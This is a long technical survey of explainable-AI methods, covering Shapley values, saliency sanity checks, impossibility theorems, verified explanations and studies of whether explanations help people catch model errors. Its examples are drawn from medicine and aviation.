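When a supplier keeps a model secret, an outside reviewer who can only submit inputs to a program like COMPAS could still use occlusion, LIME, Shapley values or a counterfactual search, but not the methods that need the model's weights. Methods that run the model many times can be too slow to use on board a vehicle. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, which is acceptable in an accident investigation but far too slow for a driver.

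### What a report must state

A reviewer can check a set of scores only by repeating the calculation, which requires knowing all the choices behind it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this. Filled in for the alarm, its main items might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the alarm |
|---|---|
| Model and output | $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, with the output itself as the quantity explained |
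| Input | Both sensors firing |
| Features and display | Two sensors, with signed and unscaled scores |
| Baseline | (0,0), both sensors silent |
| Treatment of absent features | Reading set to 0 |
| Method and accuracy | Exact Shapley values from all four inputs, with no sampling error |
| Result | 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$ |
| Known limits | The scores do not show what happens if one sensor fails |

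Two reports could give different scores for the same term of the same model if one measures the output in log-odds and the other as a probability, a choice that is easy to overlook. The asthma term in the pneumonia model is always −0.5 in log-odds. In terms of probability, it lowered the example patient's risk by 8.7 percentage points, but it would lower a risk of 7.6% by only 2.9 points.

Display choices matter especially for heat maps. A program may drop negative scores, smooth the image or hide scores below a threshold, and each step can remove evidence a reviewer would want to see.

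For a real network, the report should also give the number of samples or steps, the random seed and the exact version of the weights, since retraining can change every score. Sarpong and Commey also ask for measurements of how faithful and stable the scores are, and for the results of at least one test of whether randomising the model's weights or training labels changes them. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

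## Do post-hoc explanations describe the model truthfully?

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because a real network, unlike the smoke alarm, has no one-line formula to check an explanation against. They scramble a network to see whether its explanations change, compare methods with one another, build networks with a known fault, or prove theorems about what can be learned from a score.

### Explaining a network with random weights

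Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, from the output back to the input. After each step they made new saliency maps and measured how much these resembled the originals.

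In a second experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its examples and can only guess on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps don't depend on any real connection between pictures and labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network. A viewer would probably accept the outline of a bird as a good reason for the label "bird", but a network with random weights produces nearly the same outline.

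The integrated gradients maps still showed the bird after several layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as randomisation began. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a white digit on a black background produces a digit-shaped map even if the network is random.

Later researchers disputed parts of this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradients, including integrated gradients, responded to random weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised more basic objections to using the test to rank methods.

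One concerns the yardstick. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of random dots have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0 and the test registers a complete change. A program that ignored the network and printed random dots would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

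Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive the randomisation. If a network's early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank in both cases. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may barely change the output. When Binder and colleagues scored the same methods by covering parts of the picture and watching how the output changed, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomisation test.

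These objections are strong against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but weaker against rejecting a method whose maps don't change at all. Randomizing every layer erases everything the network learned. A map that still looks the same afterward may accurately describe how any network with that architecture reacts to edges, but it can't help an engineer find a fault the network learned in training. But passing the test is very weak evidence that a method is faithful.

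### When methods disagree

An engineer unsure which explanation method to believe might run several and look for agreement. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often find that the results disagree.

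The data scientists rarely compared the scores themselves, because 24 of them thought that numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain one braking estimate:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed (+) | Wet runway (+) |
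| 2 | Wet runway (+) | Speed (+) |
| 3 | Weight (+) | Headwind (−) |

Two of the top three features appear in both lists, so the feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same rank in both, so the rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues used their measures to compare six explanation methods across eight models and four datasets of tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed on all three kinds of data. Sarpong and Commey reported a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

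In an online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to choose which to rely on, if either. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Disagreement between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. As in the smoke alarm and landing aircraft examples, correct scores can differ, even in sign, when they measure different things or use different baselines. The interviews suggest that people assume the methods all measure the same thing, when often they don't. An engineer who first decides what to measure can rule out most of the methods before running any.

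*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree more about it. This might help if it makes the network's behaviour near each input closer to a weighted sum, since the usual methods all describe a weighted sum correctly. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can make the same mistake.

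### Planting a shortcut

A more direct test is to build a network with a fault that the experimenter knows about. In 2022, Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim added an artefact to the training images of one class so that networks would learn to rely on it. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The artefact was a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They also trained sound networks on clean images and compared explanations in three situations:

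| What a user would want to know | Network | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation show a shortcut I already suspect? | Faulty | With the artefact |
| Does anything look wrong if I suspect nothing? | Faulty | Ordinary |
| Does a sound network look guilty? | Sound | With the artefact |

The second situation matters most for safety, because an engineer who already suspects a shortcut can test for it without any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested feature attributions, concept methods and a technique that lists the training examples with the most influence on a prediction, and concluded that these methods were ineffective in that situation. The blurred background was the hardest to detect, probably because a heat map can point to a tag in a corner but blur has no particular location. Attribution methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the artefact when the network didn't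 use it.

Post-hoc explanations have also had at least one well-known success. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues made heat maps for many photographs and used a program to sort the maps into groups. In one group, made from pictures of horses, the maps highlighted a copyright notice in the corner. The classifier had learned that photographs with this notice usually showed horses, and nobody had told the researchers to look for it.

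That shortcut was visible and stayed in one place, like the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. The X-ray auditors also found their networks using the position of the patient's body, which is more like the blur. Explanations can probably reveal some unsuspected shortcuts, particularly if somebody examines hundreds of explanations together, but heat maps that show no shortcut are poor evidence that none exists. People can also manipulate explanations, so a reviewer should be even more cautious when a supplier provides both the model and its explanations.

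### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often judge a heat map by whether it highlights the disease. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten conditions. One group of radiologists outlined the relevant area in each image, and a second group did the same to show how closely experts agree. The researchers measured how much each heat map overlapped the outline and whether its hottest point fell inside it.

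All seven methods were significantly worse than the second group of radiologists at locating disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best. Its shortfall was largest for small areas and complicated shapes, and smaller when the network was more confident.

A hospital that wants heat maps to show doctors where to look should take this result seriously. As a test of faithfulness it is much less direct, because the outlines record what radiologists consider important, and the network may use something else:

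| What the network uses | What the map highlights | Match with radiologists | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased area | Diseased area | Good | Yes |
| Diseased area | Side marker | Poor | No |
| Side marker | Side marker | Poor | Yes |
| Side marker | Diseased area | Good | No |

The comparison therefore measures plausibility. It gives a high score to the map in the last row, which would hide a dangerous fault, and a low score to the one in the third row, which would reveal it. A low score could mean that the method is unfaithful or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image, and the score alone doesn't show which. The score also depends on the map's resolution. A Grad-CAM map with cells 16 pixels wide can't trace a small nodule, even if the network relies only on that nodule.

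### A theorem about attributions

The experiments leave open whether a better method might succeed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that one popular family of methods can't answer certain questions reliably. The family includes Shapley values and integrated gradients, and two properties define it:

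- A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

People usually consider both properties to be advantages. The trouble they cause is visible with a single feature $x$, which currently equals 1, and a baseline of 0. Completeness then leaves no choice, because the only score has to be $f(1)-f(0)$. Here are three functions:

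| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ a little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x-\tfrac12\rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |
| $\tfrac12-\lvert x-\tfrac12\rvert$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

All three get a score of 0, so the score doesn't show whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or do nothing. Conversely, an engineer could give a function any score by changing its value at 0, while leaving it unchanged near 1. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because a model that depends on only one of them gets the same score for it as in the one-feature case.

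For the general theorem, suppose someone wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as rising or falling, and has only the attribution to go on. Any rule for deciding has two success rates, one for each kind of model, and each is the rate for the worst model of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{success rate on rising models} + \text{success rate on falling models} \le 1$$

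For the functions in the table, a rule that answers "rising" with probability $p$ for a score of 0 is right about the first function with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. These probabilities sum to 1, as they do for a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5), so no rule beats guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values away from the input, which it nearly always does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with either behaviour near the input and suitable linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second assumption.

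Bilodeau and colleagues have two replies to the possible objection that the theorem concerns the worst case and that training doesn't specifically select awkward functions. The first uses the simple functions $ax^2-x$ and their counterparts with higher powers. Suppose the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal chance. For $a=1$, the score at $x=1$ is −0.64, yet raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. Even if $a$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

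The second reply is an experiment with ten networks trained on each of five sets of tables and three sets of images. It tested whether explanation methods could identify if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The true answers came from changing the feature and running the network. Shapley values and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The image result is perhaps less damaging than it looks, because the features were single pixels and people normally read heat maps by region.

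People do draw the conclusions that the theorem undermines. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit to patients.

The theorem still allows several ways to learn about a model. Complete and linear scores correctly divide the change from the baseline. All the usual methods work on linear models, and the gradient reliably describes the effect of a small enough change. Someone with a specific question can also query the model directly instead of using attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect of a ten-pixel watermark on the output more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features,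 so someone must already suspect the watermark to test for it this way.

Shapley values have both of the properties in this theorem, and the difficulty follows from having them. Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem, as a proof that no attribution method can have a few reasonable properties at once, is therefore not quite accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a result of that form, and a computer has checked the proof. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features.

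The two models of wet runways and heavy aircraft show why. Both fit the data perfectly, but one relies mostly on the wet runway and the other mostly on the weight. A faithful ranking must therefore put the wet runway first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. This conflict matters less for certification, because an authority approves one fixed version of a network and can do without stability, than for engineers who retrain a network and hope that earlier explanations still apply.

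### Why faithfulness is hard to score

Engineers usually measure how faithful an explanation is by deleting the features it scores highest and seeing how far the model's output falls. But deleting a feature produces an input unlike anything in the training data. If a tester greys out part of a photograph, the output may fall because the network relied on that part, or because its training data had no photographs with grey squares.

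Binder and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing patches of the picture with the matching patches from a blurred copy. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on images with the features removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the retrained network is a different network and may have learned to use other features.

Even if features could be deleted perfectly, testers would still have to decide what to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that three accepted criteria can give conflicting results for the same model and input. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation's scores predict the effect of changing features. Sufficiency measures how much output is lost when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost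 when they are removed.

In their example, a model has four features, all switched on, and an output of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the results for three explanations, with the best in each column in bold:

| Scores for the four features | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
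|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first matches the single-feature effects exactly, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own. The results conflict because some features act together, not because of measurement error.

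Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores doesn't. "Feature 1 matters" could mean that the output depends on it or that it is enough to produce the output. If either of two smoke sensors can trigger an alarm and both are firing, sensor 1 is enough to sound the alarm, but the alarm doesn't depend on it.

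American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these with Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of credit together raise the risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. A late payment adds 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payment and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

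This explains the disagreement better than the view that one criterion must be right, but whoever commissions the explanation then has to choose between them. An engineer should ask for comprehensiveness when checking whether a system survives the loss of a sensor, and for sufficiency when finding out which readings could trigger a shutdown on their own. A report that a method "scored well on faithfulness" is of little use unless it states the criterion and how features were removed.

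### Explanations with proofs

A verified explanation avoids much of this by making one exact claim and proving it. The engineer chooses a range $\varepsilon$ and looks for a set $E$ of features such that, if those features keep their values, no change within the range to the others can alter the decision:

$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in E, \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all other } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

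The set should also be as small as possible, since holding every feature fixed satisfies the condition trivially.

The landing warning, for example, sounds when the stopping distance exceeds 1,000 metres, and an aircraft at 70 metres per second on a wet runway needs 1,633. If the speed may vary by 10 metres per second either way, the warning still sounds throughout the range on a wet runway, because even at 60 the aircraft needs 1,200 metres. On a dry runway at 70 it would need only 817 metres, and the warning would not sound. The verified explanation is therefore "the runway is wet". If the speed may vary by 20, the aircraft could be doing 50 and need only 833 metres on the wet runway, so the explanation must also include the speed.

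To explain a network's decision, a program frees one feature at a time, letting its value vary, and uses a verifier to check whether any combination of changes to the freed features can alter the decision. If the verifier proves that none can, the feature stays free. If it finds one that does, the program restores the feature's original value and adds the feature to the explanation. The resulting explanation is minimal, meaning that none of its features can also be freed without allowing the decision to change, but testing the features in a different order can produce a different explanation.

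If the program tests features one at a time, this takes at least one proof per feature, and each proof can take exponential time. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues reduced the computation by using a smaller, simplified network, built so that an explanation proved for it also holds for the original. If the simplified network is too crude to give a proof, the program adds detail and tries again.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) addresses cases where the verifier runs out of time before deciding whether a feature belongs in the explanation. Earlier methods include the undecided feature to be safe, so the explanation for a large network can consist mostly of features for which the proof failed. The new method puts undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary in later steps. In a nine-feature network for diagnosing breast cancer,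 the older method returned features 6, 7 and 9, two of them only because the verifier had timed out. For features 6, 8 and 9, the new method found actual changes that alter the diagnosis, and it listed 7 as undecided.

They also speeded up the search by testing features in batches and reusing work from one proof in the next. These are their results for pictures of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels:

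| Units in the network | Allowed change in brightness | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not separated | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not separated | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

With the older definition, the computation took about four hours on the largest network and confirmed none of the pixels. The last row is an average over only three pictures. A person cannot take in an explanation that covers 58% of a picture when over half of that explanation is undecided. The pixels with confirmed changes are easier to read. In one picture, they marked where altering a few strokes would turn the digit into another.

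Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is far worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, even if the network is closer to making the second mistake. Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards the dangerous answer. It then searches for the longest run from the top of this ranking that can change within the range, in any direction, without the dangerous answer overtaking the correct one. The search halves the list at each step to keep the number of proofs small. This guarantee reverses the previous kind, since the highlighted pixels vary and all the others stay fixed. It doesn't cover changes to the other pixels or rule out a third answer winning.

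Both guarantees are faithful by construction, unlike any heat map. If a verified explanation of a COVID-19 diagnosis contained only the side marker, it would prove that no change to the lungs within the range could alter the diagnosis, and a doctor would need no further evidence of a shortcut. However, the proof covers only changes within that range. Changing every pixel by a quarter of full brightness is a large disturbance for a digit, but a healthy lung and a diseased one may differ by more than that in the areas relevant to the diagnosis. The proof also doesn't explain how the network reached its decision.

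Verified explanations are probably practical already for the estimates of Vidot's braking network, which has only 15 inputs and whose 59 units put it between the two small networks that took under a minute. Camera networks are harder to explain this way. The largest network in the table has 17 million parameters, compared with 138 million for VGG-16, and its makers trained it specifically to be easy to verify. An accident investigator with one recorded image could wait 74 minutes for an explanation, but only if engineers had trained the network for easy verification before the accident.

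## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation can prevent an accident only if somebody acts on it. In operation, a pilot, doctor or plant operator sees a network's advice with an explanation and decides whether to follow the advice. Explanations are meant to improve safety by helping this person accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### What average accuracy hides

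Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Three doctors use it:

| Doctor | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
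|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Doctor A relies on the network too much, B relies on it too little, and C does some of both, yet all three are equally accurate. If an explanation led B to behave like A, average accuracy would stay the same, but B would stop catching the network's errors.

Average accuracy becomes more misleading as networks improve. If a network is right 990 times in 1,000, an operator who accepts every output scores 99%. An operator who catches all ten errors but wrongly overrules 20 correct outputs scores only 98%. A study that reports accuracy alone would rank the first operator higher, even though that operator catches no errors. Designers who count on a person as the backup need to know the share of the network's errors that the person lets through. In the earlier formula for monitored systems, this share is the chance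 that the protection fails when the network has erred.

### A readable model and an unusual flat

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a model that computed a simple weighted sum of each flat's features. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. In most of the experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everybody saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented. The weights people saw were the ones the model used, so an unfaithful explanation could not have caused the results.

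People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The first experiment tested whether people would catch the model's mistake on a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this flat far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

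Two changes to the procedure removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its errors as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some people saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat. The participants were online workers rather than estate agents, so professionals might be harder to distract.

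### Explanations compared with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI was usually much better than the people in the many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time working alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. People do best in such an experiment by accepting everything the AI says, so anything that makes them more compliant looks like an improvement.

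Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had picked out.

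On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, so they caught some of its errors. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

The average again combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to spot, which may have taught people to be wary.

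For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations in which a person had chosen the phrases. These did not lead to significantly better decisions than the automatic explanations.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues published a similar test with clinicians in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

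Each clinician received some predictions from a standard model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), explanations did not mitigate the harm.

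According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Experiments with planted shortcuts had tested whether an explanation would reveal the fault. These heat maps did reveal it, but clinicians still followed the advice, which is more worrying than if the heat maps had failed to show the bias.

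### Newer trials and reviews

Several reviews from 2026 combine experiments of this kind. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies. People who got AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who got the same kind of advice without explanations. A difference of 0.09 means the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of those who got only the advice.

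Even that advantage may be overstated. It was 0.05 in the studies with the soundest methods, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with the weakest. The type of explanation (feature scores, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This looks more favourable to explanations than Haag's result, but it comes from comparing different experiments, so some other difference between them may be responsible.

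Explanations have also had mixed effects on clinicians. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work. In one experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time. An AI prediction raised this to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

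The most encouraging recent trial involved written explanations instead of heat maps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, by now an old language model, in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
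|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |

The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's explanation was wrong as well as its diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to identify errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong advice as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. The 7-point advantage over the bare diagnosis must therefore have come from something else. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps, and the radiologists were also readier to accept its correct diagnoses when the accompanying text contained mistakes. An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's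 correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much human review helps. If radiologists follow 30% of the network's wrong diagnoses, their review cuts the rate of uncaught errors by a factor of about three. The monitored controller described earlier needed a safeguard that missed only one error in 100,000. Case-by-case human review can still be valuable, but it cannot be that reliable.

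### Why people accept explained mistakes

Checking advice takes effort, and people who skip the check may be acting sensibly from their own point of view. A check is worth making if

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance, as the person sees it, that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss this would avoid, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose an operator thinks the advice is wrong once in 50 times, a check would reveal half the errors, and an undetected error costs an hour of extra work. Checking then saves 36 seconds on average. A two-minute check isn't worth it, but a 30-second one is.

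An explanation can lower $q$, making people less likely to check. Many people take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations of wrong advice can create. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) studied 200 people who classified prices with AI advice. Explanations directly reduced harmful uses of the advice, but they indirectly led to over-reliance by making the AI seem more competent and making people feel that the AI was responsible instead of them.

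Whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes depends partly on how much work it takes to check. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They did little when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. Many explanations of a model's readings of medical images have the same problem, because a doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung still has to read the X-ray to learn whether the patch is diseased.

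*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance in some of them to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made clinicians less accurate on their own, and relying on AI restored their accuracy. Such reliance helps when the advice is good but leaves clinicians with little protection against bad advice.

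Most of this evidence comes from medicine and from online workers, but pilots can also miss a system's mistakes. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine fire message. The pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. The study shows that trained people may not use contrary evidence in front of them, but it doesn't show what effect an explanation would have had, because the message came without one.

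### Designs that make checking easier

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, as in the third flat-price experiment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of forcing people to think: making them wait for the advice and showing it only on request. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than simply showing the advice with an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably choose one that reduced over-reliance less.

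Deciding before seeing advice doesn't always produce the best average accuracy. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the advice before making their own assessment. People who have already decided give less weight to advice, which helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. If the AI is usually more accurate than the doctor, showing its advice first may raise average accuracy but make the doctor less useful as an independent check.

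A second design leaves out the recommendation. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed that a program should instead give evidence for and against whatever hypothesis the user is considering. Le and colleagues built such a program around a quantity called the weight of evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

Suppose a doctor suspects heart failure, and consider some invented percentages. If 60% of patients with heart failure have an enlarged heart, but only 20% of other patients do, an enlarged heart is evidence for heart failure with a weight of log 3, or +1.1. If 10% of patients with heart failure have a fever, compared with 40% of others, a fever is evidence against it with a weight of −1.4. The doctor sees both numbers and has to weigh them, because the program doesn't recommend a diagnosis. In Le and colleagues' experiments,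 people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with a recommendation and relied less on the program, although under-reliance rose slightly.

Showing people more than one option is not enough to help them catch a model's mistakes. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both possible answers, people did no better than with a confidence score. GPT-4's ranked list of five diagnoses gave a short justification for each, but radiologists followed it most when it was wrong. Both designs still put the AI's preferred answer first.

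The content of an explanation can also make the explanation easier to check. If the stated reason for a landing warning is a wet runway, the crew can compare it with the latest runway report in seconds, but they have no quick way to check a display that attributes 617 metres of the stopping distance to the runway surface. Explanations could also describe the system's weaknesses. Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task, in which people manage a process that keeps changing. Such a task is closer to a plant operator's work than labelling reviews is.

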